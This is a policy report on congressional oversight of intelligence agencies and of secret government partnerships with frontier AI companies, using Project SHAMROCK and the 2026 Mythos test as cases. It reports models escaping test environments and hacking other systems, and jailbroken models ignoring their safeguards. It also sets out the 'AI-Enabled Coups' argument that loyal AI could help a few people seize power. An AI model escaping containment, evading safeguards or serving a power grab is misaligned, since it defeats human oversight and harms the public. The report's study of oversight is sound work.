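Holman reported for PBS, in *Congressional committees role in overseeing intelligence failures*, that Goss, then chairman of the House committee, rejected the commission's claim that the committees lacked the power to be effective. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, objected that the commission had made its recommendations without hearings or a staff investigation. This is a reason to doubt whether the proposed remedies would have worked, but it casts less doubt on the diagnosis, because the commission had interviewed many members and staff and found widespread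 dissatisfaction in both parties.

### Party loyalty

Zegart thinks party matters less than incentives that affect Democrats and Republicans alike. But Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, found that committees tend to give less of their attention to overseeing the executive branch when the president's party controls their chamber. Johnson noticed a similar pattern in Goss, who criticised the Clinton administration's handling of intelligence but became an advocate for the agencies under George W. Bush.

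The Congress of 2025 and 2026 is a useful test of why oversight is weak, because many of the most important changes at the agencies were public. Tulsi Gabbard cut her office's staff by about 40 per cent in 2025. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to cut more than 1,000 jobs over several years. The administration fired at least two people who had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, found that the Republican-run Congress had given the state of the agencies little scrutiny. Members did not need secret documents or technical knowledge to ask about the firings, so party loyalty explains their inaction better than secrecy or inexperience does.

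Some Republicans may have agreed with the cuts. In The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, even a critic of the administration who had helped write the 2004 law creating Gabbard's office accepted that the office had grown too large. The critic still called Congress "AWOL". Congress had let Section 702, an important foreign surveillance law, expire on 14 June 2026, and Trump had put Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background, in charge of the intelligence agencies without a Senate hearing. Some Republican senators complained about the lapse in surveillance powers, but their complaints had changed nothing by the time of the article.

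Jim Himes has promised more scrutiny once Democrats take over the House committee in January 2027. He wants to investigate the firings and staff cuts, and whether analysts avoid controversial subjects for fear of retaliation. He says an official survey showed that staff had begun to feel "very real political pressure" in 2025, and he is trying to get other internal reports declassified. The committee will also examine the administration's relationships with defence and intelligence contractors, and American covert efforts abroad. Himes has not said how the investigations will proceed.

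Reynolds and Maehr would lead one to expect this pattern, and Republicans can easily dismiss the inquiries as partisan. CNAS's *Intelligence Oversight Priorities for the 116th Congress* (2019) describes how members of the Senate committee worked across party lines to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election, while cooperation broke down in the House committee's investigation. Himes will have a stronger case if Republicans help gather the evidence, even if they disagree about what it means.

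### Successes that stay secret

Defenders of the committees argue that outsiders miss much of the committees' best work. Ross says good bipartisan oversight happens every day but rarely makes headlines. Officials may abandon a plan because they expect a committee to object or do not want to explain it at a hearing. Zegart calls this anticipatory oversight and accepts that it looks like no oversight from outside.

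A few oversight successes have become visible. In 2009 a congressional aide told Zegart that the Senate had objected to three satellite programmes over the previous five years, and that two of them had since ended. The aide added that they had kept their funding longer than they should have.

*Tip-toeing through the tulips with Congress*, a study of secret American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, finds that attention from Congress significantly constrained presidents by making covert action more damaging politically and riskier to carry out. This effect was independent of formal rules and party disputes. The study draws on the Congressional Record, statistical models and cases including Chile, Angola and Afghanistan. Its findings suggest that the committees can influence a president without a veto, but that they depend on other members taking an interest, which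 is difficult when only a few people know about an operation.

Nobody can calculate the committees' success rate from the cases that become public, because secrecy hides both failures and successes. For example, the public did not know for years that Pat Roberts had dropped Graham's proposal to assess the CIA's interrogation programme.

### When deference is agreement

A committee may also leave a programme alone because its members support it. Johnson cites research on Congress as a whole that found most oversight occurs amid general support for an agency's work. Hamilton thought overseers should be both "partners and critics". A member who has examined a programme and found it sound has no reason to obstruct it.

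Even after Snowden made the collection of phone records public, most members of the Senate committee voted to keep it. The committee's earlier silence therefore probably reflected approval more than ignorance or timidity.

But members' agreement is a good defence only if they have heard the case against a programme. In a closed hearing, the agency's officials may be the only witnesses, and the people affected cannot reply. The House voted to end the NSA's bulk collection only after a public debate that had been impossible while the programme was secret.

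## Would the notification laws reach a classified partnership with an AI company?

The notification laws would cover only part of a classified partnership with an AI company. If an intelligence agency used the company's models for an important new activity, it would have to tell both intelligence committees, and a covert action would need a presidential finding. But the Pentagon could use the same models militarily without sending Congress the contract, and the White House could make its own agreement with the company without telling any committee.

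Secrecy matters here partly because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, might help a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse, but AI systems that did their work might not refuse. Senior officials or a company's leaders could make the systems loyal to themselves, openly or secretly, or deny everyone else the strongest capabilities. They could keep that advantage for longer if few outsiders knew about it.

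The argument is a forecast about more powerful systems, and no government is known to have used AI in this way. Even readers who doubt the forecast have ordinary reasons to want Congress informed, because a secret partnership could also hide illegal surveillance or a model that makes serious mistakes. The closest precedent for such a partnership involved telegrams and lasted thirty years.

### Project SHAMROCK

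From August 1945 to May 1975, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States, and the government never obtained a search warrant for them. The Church Committee called this arrangement, Project SHAMROCK, probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. In the project's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

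#### What the companies were promised

During the Second World War, military censors could read all international messages. The Army wanted to keep its access to foreign traffic after the war, so on 18 August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York. An ITT official refused. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT agreed on condition that the attorney general found the programme legal. RCA's president also wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

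The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The Church Committee found no evidence that Attorney General Tom Clark gave the companies the assurance they wanted in 1945, but all three were supplying telegrams by early October.

Executives asked for firmer promises in 1947. That December, Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face federal prosecution. He said he was speaking for President Harry Truman, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next defense secretary, Louis Johnson, repeated the promise in 1949. Nobody the committee interviewed knew of any later assurance.

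#### Who knew

In June 1948 the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees learned of the government's position with the companies, because Forrestal's office wanted to relax the law against disclosing messages. The Senate committee approved an amendment in a closed session but let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. The Defense Department did not want a public debate, and the bill died. A department official still thought the effort had given the administration enough "ammunition" to continue. The programme ran for another 27 years without the change in the law.

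Fewer people then knew of the programme. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known of it. Inside the NSA, the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. At the companies, mid-level executives kept the arrangement going because they assumed that someone had properly approved it. When L. Britt Snider, a Church Committee investigator, questioned the Senate's armed services and appropriations committees in 1975, each had only one aide cleared for NSA information. Snider (1999) recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that neither aide knew of anything the NSA had done that would worry an overseer.

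New equipment made the programme much more intrusive. At first the NSA sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and several witnesses said there was too much material to select messages by content. RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 the NSA could search the tapes electronically, including for the names of Americans on its watch lists. The companies never asked what the NSA was extracting, and the NSA never told them. An AI partnership could also become more intrusive whenever the company replaces its model with a stronger one, even if the contract stays the same.

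#### How it came out

In May 1975 the Church Committee received the CIA's Family Jewels, which mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. Snider asked the NSA about it and got no answer for weeks. After the committee sent written questions in July, the agency offered to brief only Frank Church and John Tower, the committee's two leaders, and Snider could not find a time when both were free. A leak to the *New York Times* in August ended the delay. The official who then briefed Snider did not know how the programme had begun or who had approved it. Tordella, by then retired, later told Snider most of the story.

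President Gerald Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish the report, and Attorney General Edward Levi made the same request in person. The committee voted to publish anyway, largely along party lines as Snider remembers it, and Church read it aloud on 6 November 1975. As of 1999, Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had published information over a president's objection that it was classified.

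Even that inquiry missed important documents. In March 1976 the Defense Department told the committee that an NSA employee had been holding a file on the programme that described the Army's 1945 visits to the companies. A month later the department reported nine more papers in the National Archives, including the record of the 1948 approach to Congress.

Tordella had warned that exposure would bring lawsuits against the companies and discourage others from helping the government. Snider had shared that worry and recommended leaving out the companies' names. People did sue the companies, but Snider later concluded that companies had continued to cooperate. Lawyers became more involved, and agencies and companies put their agreements in writing.

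### What the government has agreed with AI companies

Most of the known arrangements with AI companies are less secret than SHAMROCK was, because the government has announced that they exist, but it has said much less about their terms.

The Pentagon has the largest partnerships with AI companies. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's (the administration's name for the Defense Department) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", which could cover anything from summarising reports to helping choose targets.

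Anthropic, a leading AI company, is missing from the list because of a dispute over limits on how the military could use its Claude models. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that the department was litigating to remove earlier contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The dispute gave outsiders some idea of what the two sides had negotiated, but a company that accepts the government's terms has less reason to reveal them.

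The Commerce Department runs a separate testing programme through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Government testers can examine models before and after release. Companies may also supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, but they also let a few officials use capabilities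 the public does not have.

In June 2026, the White House added a third arrangement through an executive order that provided for voluntary government review of models before release. Soon afterwards, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was concerned about people turning models into weapons, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). On 4 August, officials met companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for the reviews. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

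Under the framework, companies would give the government access to their models at least 30 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). This would reportedly apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Officials had no plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

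#### Has any committee seen the framework?

No public report shows that a congressional committee has received the August framework. A news article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that only the participating companies would see the details, which, read literally, excludes Congress. But the article appeared when the framework was new, and officials could have privately given a committee a copy since. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" the day after the meeting.

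### Classified is different from unpublished

Only some of these arrangements are classified. The Pentagon's agreements concern classified networks, and much of what the models do there will be classified too, but that does not make every contract term secret. OpenAI published its own account of an earlier Pentagon agreement in February 2026. The August framework is unpublished, but reports about it do not describe it as classified.

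The same is true of some basic facts about who is in charge. In November 2026 the Pentagon's main AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only two officials on its website. Spokespeople would not say who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office used to publish more about its leadership, so it seems to be withholding this information by choice rather than because it needs to protect a secret.

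A committee needs secure rooms and cleared staff to examine a classified document, and members cannot discuss it publicly. Ordinary committee staff can read a document that is only unpublished, and outside experts can help them. Officials might object that the unpublished document contains a company's trade secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep such secrets from the public, but states that it gives no authority to withhold information from Congress.

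In one respect, though, an unpublished agreement is harder for Congress to find than a classified one. An official who classifies a document has to apply formal rules, and a programme with its own access list can trigger a duty to notify Congress. Leaving an unclassified document unpublished triggers no such duty. A classified AI partnership, in which a company supplies, adapts or tests frontier models on classified terms, might therefore come to a committee's attention sooner than an informal, unclassified understanding.

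### Five ways to use the same model

Notification depends mainly on what the government does with a model and which agency does it. The five hypothetical cases below could all involve the same company and model.

| Case | Duty to tell Congress | Who hears | What could go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA uses the model to search intercepted messages | Report significant intelligence activities, including planned ones | Both intelligence committees | A stronger model that the NSA treats as a routine upgrade |
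| The Pentagon buys the model for military planning | No general duty to send the contract, but prior notice of a special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees | Limits on use, errors and the missions involved |
| The White House agrees with companies on early access to new models | None, unless the agreement involves an intelligence activity | No committee automatically | The agreement itself and the test results |
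| The CIA uses the model in a covert action abroad | Report a finding before the action starts, with exceptions | Both intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | The company's name and how much the model does |
| The FBI uses the model in criminal investigations | No general duty to report a new tool | The judiciary committees, if they ask | Whose data the model searches and how often it is wrong |

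#### The NSA tool

The notification laws are strongest for a classified partnership with an AI company when it is not a covert action. The general duty to inform both intelligence committees would apply, and so would the stricter rules on controlled access programmes if the NSA gave the tool its own access list.

The notification laws are weak here because the NSA decides whether the tool is important enough to report. Officials could argue that they already collect the messages and have only changed how they read them. The NSA could have made the same argument about magnetic tape in 1964. The argument would be poor if the model let analysts search far more Americans' messages than before, because that would affect those people in a new way.

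The NSA could also brief only the Gang of Four, as it did with its surveillance after 2001, although the statute entitles both full committees to the information.

#### The Pentagon contract

If one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies uses the model for intelligence work, the intelligence committees should hear about it. A headquarters that uses it to plan supply routes or air strikes is doing military work, which the armed services committees oversee. Those committees review the defence budget every year, but a budget line can show how much money the department wants for AI without showing what a contract permits.

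The rule is firmer for special access programmes, the Defense Department's most tightly restricted projects. Section 119 of Title 10 generally requires the department to notify the armed services and appropriations committees and wait 30 days before starting one. The defence secretary can withhold sensitive details from the regular reports and give them only to the committees' chairmen and senior minority members, a restricted group much like the Gang of Eight but with different members. But an ordinary contract to run a model on a classified network need not be a special access programme.

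Without a specific duty to notify Congress, the Pentagon can sign agreements with AI companies and disclose little about them. In her letter of 6 July, Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of how it would use the tools covered by its eight agreements of May 2026, or what safeguards it had. She asked for the full text of the agreements by 20 July, in unclassified form where possible. She also asked whether the department used AI to select targets or to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data it buys from companies.

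As a single senator in the minority, Warren could not force an answer, and her letter does not show what officials may have told committee chairmen in private. But her request for the exact wording was reasonable. Permission for any "lawful" use excludes only what the law forbids, and Warren pointed out that no law bans the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Congress also needs to know how government lawyers interpret the limits that do exist. When members voted on the NSA's phone records programme in 2011, they could read the statute, but most had not read the government's explanation of how it was using that statute.

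#### The White House agreement

The reporting laws apply least clearly to agreements like the August framework. The president must report intelligence activities, but these do not ordinarily include asking companies to submit new models for safety review. If the NSA carried out the tests, its part might count as an intelligence activity. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee the Commerce Department's testing. They can ask for information but have no general right to advance notice of each agreement.

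White House staff are harder to question than Commerce officials because presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest advisers do not have to testify. Congress could instead learn of an agreement from the companies. A committee can subpoena a company with less risk of a constitutional fight, but it would first need a reason to suspect that an agreement existed.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were testing harmful capabilities and governments were using them, "we wouldn't know", because neither the framework nor the government's evaluations were public. Nothing published about the framework suggests that it lets officials use unreleased models for their own purposes. But if a later agreement did, and no intelligence agency took part, the notification laws would probably not require anyone to tell Congress. Such an agreement would be closer to the exclusive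 access that Davidson and colleagues fear than anything the government has announced.

#### The covert action abroad

If the CIA secretly used a model to run thousands of false online identities and turn a foreign public against its government, the president would have to sign a finding and report it. This is the only one of the five cases in which the law allows the president to notify the Gang of Eight alone.

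The finding might include little about AI. The duty to disclose the use of outsiders does not cover the government's own contractors, so the finding could omit an AI company with a CIA contract. Members would have to ask which company supplied the model, whether it knew the purpose, and who checked the text written under the false identities.

A model could also enlarge an operation that Congress already knows about. The president would have to report the change only if it amounted to a "significant undertaking". Replacing fifty human writers with software that does the work of fifty thousand might cost little and need no new legal authority. The president could still decide that the change was significant because exposure would damage diplomatic relations. But the president does not have to weigh the scale of an operation, which AI would change most.

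#### The law enforcement use

If FBI agents use the model to search records in fraud cases, the covert action rules do not apply, because the statute excludes traditional law enforcement. The judiciary committees oversee the FBI's criminal work and can demand documents, but no general law requires the bureau to tell them whenever it adopts new software. Defendants might learn about the tool in court, but people whose records it searched without result would probably never find out.

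The answer changes if the FBI uses the same model to look for foreign spies. That is intelligence work, so the intelligence committees are entitled to be told about significant activities. An agency that does both law enforcement and intelligence could buy one system for both, leaving each committee informed about only part of its use.

### Why most cases fall outside the Gang of Eight

Notice of the NSA tool can't be limited to the Gang of Eight, so it should go to both full committees, which are entitled to it. The White House agreement and the FBI's criminal work also have no Gang of Eight option, but Congress may get no notice of them at all because they fall outside the reporting law. A matter too ordinary for the Gang of Eight has therefore not necessarily gone to a larger group.

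Under these rules, an administration that wanted fewer members of Congress to know about a model could also have the White House or a military office handle it instead of an intelligence agency. Officials often have good practical reasons for such choices, and nothing public shows that they made the 2026 agreements to avoid Congress. But a committee that sees only the work of the agencies it oversees would find it hard to tell whether officials made such a choice for practical reasons or to avoid Congress.

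Congress's control over funding might not help much either. The telegraph companies took no payment for SHAMROCK, and if an AI company gave the government free access to a model, Congress would have little funding to cut.

### What the pending bills would add

Three measures from 2026 bear on these gaps. The House intelligence committee approved its intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 on 20 July. The bill would increase investment in AI, expand oversight powers and tighten financial accountability, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). An intelligence bill is a natural place to require notice of AI tools at the NSA or CIA, but it would do little about a military contract or a White House agreement unless its text explicitly covered them.

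By mid-July the House and Senate also had their own versions of the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes both as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These limits give officials a personal reason to send reports on time, which the covert action law does not.

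The most detailed proposal on AI companies is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent reported on in October. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put it forward. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, and give the defence secretary 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to report:

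- their security practices, and who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training
- national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

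These reports would give the Pentagon a much better record of what can go wrong with the models it buys, including cases in which a model evades its safeguards or acts without instructions. Congress could then ask for specific documents instead of general assurances. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, which is also the customer, and they concern the companies' conduct more than the government's, so the Pentagon could keep quiet about how it used a model even if the company complied fully.

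Committee approval and sponsorship create no legal duties. Any of these bills not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

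## Could the committees judge what they were told about frontier AI?

Members of Congress could judge only part of what officials told them about a frontier model. An official can explain in an oral briefing what an agency uses a model for, but members without notes can't check test results or contract terms. In June 2026 a senator with unusually good access to classified information publicly described a classified AI test, and a government official then gave a much narrower account of it. AI companies tell Congress a good deal about the models they sell, but they cannot speak as freely about classified work.

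### Mark Warner and the Mythos test

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations, including the NSA, use the model to find weaknesses in important systems before attackers did.

Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and a member of the Gang of Eight, told a conference in Washington on 16 April that Mythos could "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems", according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026).

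In April Warner had described only what the model could do. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June he went further and said it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, as quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for cyber operations. Warner may have learned more since April, or he may have been retelling the same story in stronger terms.

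None of the witnesses could check the claim. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses for the open session, from a technology trade association and three research groups, and none from the government. Three days before the session, Senator Elizabeth Warren had complained in a letter about the absence of administration officials (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

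Later in June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a different account. The official said Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run a joint testing exercise in which Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

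The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because the official did not say that Mythos had failed to get into any system. The official was anonymous and may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result, while Warner named his source. But someone who read only Warner's words would probably have imagined something much worse than a government test for weak points in its own systems.

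Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that, after *The Economist* quoted Warner, many social media users claimed the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, replied that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out caveats.

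The details mattered for policy. Warner had made the remark while arguing that the government should have to test the most advanced models before release, and in July he introduced a bill to require it, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched them off for all customers. Lawfare, a national security law website, traces the order to concerns a business leader had raised with the government, so Warner's remark probably did not cause it. But anyone deciding whether the order was sensible needed to know how dangerous Mythos was and how it compared with other models. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting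 flaws but "not uniquely good".

### What a test report or a technical aide could have settled

The confusion was mostly between vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A tester can find a flaw in minutes and still fail to get in if the flawed program is switched off or a second defence blocks the way. "Broke into" suggests a successful exploit, but the official would confirm only that the model had found vulnerabilities quickly.

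The starting point matters just as much. Testers often give an attacking tool a map of the network, the source code of its programs or an ordinary employee's account, to find as many flaws as possible in the time they have. If a model reaches secret files from an employee's account, the result is worrying evidence about the network's internal defences, but it doesn't show that a foreign hacker could get in from outside. Classified networks are usually kept separate from the public internet.

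| Question | Warner's account | The official's account | What a test report could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Mythos do? | Broke into systems | Identified certain vulnerabilities | Which flaws it used to gain access, if any |
| How much did it affect? | Almost all classified systems | Highly sensitive systems, with no number given | A list of the systems tested |
| How long did it take? | Hours | Hours to find some flaws | The time needed for each step |
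| What help did it have? | Not stated | Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran the test | The access, tools and human help at the start |

The whole last column could have fit on a single page. With that page, Warner could have chosen accurate words or seen that they were too secret to use in an open hearing.

An aide who had worked in security testing could have got much of the same information by asking Rudd whether the model had only found flaws or had also broken in, though Rudd might not have known. At his confirmation hearing, senators questioned his lack of experience in digital warfare and intelligence, and he said he would draw on current officials' insights, according to The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee defends record during Senate hearing*. If he relied on them here, Warner was hearing a general's summary of what specialists had found, and a cleared aide could have asked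 the specialists directly.

Neither account records whether Rudd gave Warner anything in writing or whether an aide was present, so better conditions might not have prevented the confusion. A classified report would have helped Warner most before he spoke. It could not have ended the public argument afterwards, because he could not have quoted from it. Rockefeller lacked technical help when officials briefed him on NSA surveillance in 2003.

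### What an overseer would need to know about a model

A member who learns that an agency is secretly using a frontier model needs answers to at least five questions. The member can get reasonably good answers to some of them from an oral briefing.

| Question | What an official can explain aloud | What needs documents or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can instruct the model? | Which offices use it, and whether company staff help | The list of accounts, and who can change its standing instructions |
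| What does it refuse to do? | The main prohibitions | Whether it still refuses when a user rephrases the request |
| What logs exist? | Whether the agency keeps them, and for how long | Whether they are complete, and what they show |
| How did the company or agency change it for government use? | That it has fewer safeguards or extra training | The exact changes, and their side effects |
| What did tests find? | The most serious result | The methods, failures and untested uses |

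Committee members could learn some basic facts about frontier AI simply by asking. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA in June 2026 to help it use the Mythos model, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). The report relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has confirmed whether the agency uses the model to attack foreign networks. A member could ask whether those engineers only maintain the software or also help decide what it does.

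Refusals are harder to explain because they can come from a model's training, from written instructions that the operator places ahead of every request, or from a separate filter. An agency can remove instructions or a filter in an afternoon, but it usually needs the developer's help to change the training. Public documents may not help. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, but Lawfare reports that the company has said the document does not apply to special-purpose models. A senator who read it therefore could not assume that the NSA's version follows it.

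A briefer might truthfully tell a member that a model refuses to search for Americans without a legal basis. The member would still not know whether it refuses every time, or how it recognises a legal basis. Someone has to run hundreds of varied requests and count the failures to find out.

Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. Anthropic introduced a policy of keeping all data sent to Mythos and Fable for 30 days, which it said would help it defend against new kinds of attack. Thirty days may be long enough to catch a hacker but would be very short for a congressional investigation. The policy also does not determine what data an agency keeps when it runs a model on its own classified network.

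Officials are building a more systematic way to answer the question about tests. Trump's June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmarking process for frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so a committee that received the results could compare models without relying on words like "powerful".

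The NSA would have a conflict of interest, because it would be evaluating models it also wants to use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities. A committee that doubted the NSA's results would have few people to ask for a second opinion, since its own staff is small and the government's auditors have limited access to intelligence agencies.

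Members can try out a model, an advantage that overseers of covert action lack. In spring 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of how jailbroken models, which someone has manipulated into ignoring their safeguards, might help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Republican, typed in questions for a short time and called what he saw "very scary", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A demonstration can mislead, because whoever runs it picks the examples. Committee staff could learn more from testing a model for an hour than from spending that hour with an official, if they chose the questions and used the same version as the agency.

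### Models change faster than reviews

Anthropic released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June 2026, less than two months after Warner's April remark. Straight Arrow reported soon afterwards that the company had already finished testing a successor to Mythos.

The review that the law requires after 180 days looks slow by comparison. If the president had told the Gang of Eight on 9 June about a covert action that used Anthropic's newest model, the first review would have been due on 6 December. By then, the agency could have replaced the model, and logs of the first month's use, if kept for 30 days, would have been gone for almost four months. The law requires earlier notice of a new model only if the change is significant.

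A full investigation would fall much further behind. The Senate committee approved its finished study of CIA interrogation three years and nine months after voting to begin it. A company that replaced its main model only twice a year would have released seven more in that time.

Agencies may also change suppliers. Cyber Command is building systems that let it swap in models from any vendor, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said operators might want an open-source Chinese model or something "very boutique". This makes military sense, because a dispute with one company would not leave operators without tools. But a committee could spend weeks learning what one company's model refuses to do, then find that the agency has switched to a model with different limits.

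General AI education also goes out of date. The Senate held three AI briefings for all senators during the 2023–2024 Congress, and many of the advances they covered are now obsolete, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

Rapid upgrades are less of a problem for some of the five questions than for others. Rules on who may instruct a model, how long an agency keeps logs and what a contract forbids can stay the same through many upgrades. A committee that understood those rules could concentrate its limited technical help on what had changed in each release. If the agency kept a copy of each version it used, investigators could also review past events more easily by giving the old model the same request and seeing what it did. The CIA's interrogation tapes would have offered a similar check on the written record if the agency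 had not destroyed them.

### What members asked for in 2026

Members of both parties tried to learn more about frontier AI during the year, with mixed results.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they sought | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee | An account of new models with advanced hacking abilities | OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing |
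| 4 August | Warner and four other Democratic senators | A written statement of policy on frontier models | Not known |
| 14 September | Chuck Schumer | A classified briefing for all senators | None scheduled when he asked |
| 24 September | Todd Young, a Republican senator | Formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers | Not known |
| 29 October | Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees | A closed briefing on AI use in the White House | No public reply known |

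The companies were the most forthcoming. OpenAI told Axios it had briefed Senate and House committees several times that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do and what this meant for national security. Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security Committee's Republican chairman, said such meetings helped ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

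The senators who wrote in August asked for a written, unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Members who missed a briefing could read such an answer later, and the public could see whatever did not need to be secret. The senators were responding to what they saw as unpredictable treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

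Schumer's request would have reached the most people. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that he wanted senior officials to explain the unpublished framework for reviewing models, the controls that keep advanced chips from China, and the defence of hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a similar briefing in July 2023. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* quotes him calling that session a "candid, wake up call". Such briefings are better for spreading basic knowledge than for testing a claim, because in an hour 70 senators would have less than a minute each, even without a presentation.

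In his letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Young instead asked for the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, to hold formal discussions with AI developers and cyber experts so that officials would better understand the threats (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Congress would learn from these talks only if someone passed on the results. But the request suggests that Young, a Republican senator, thought the administration still had things to learn, and officials who do not understand a model cannot brief Congress well about it.

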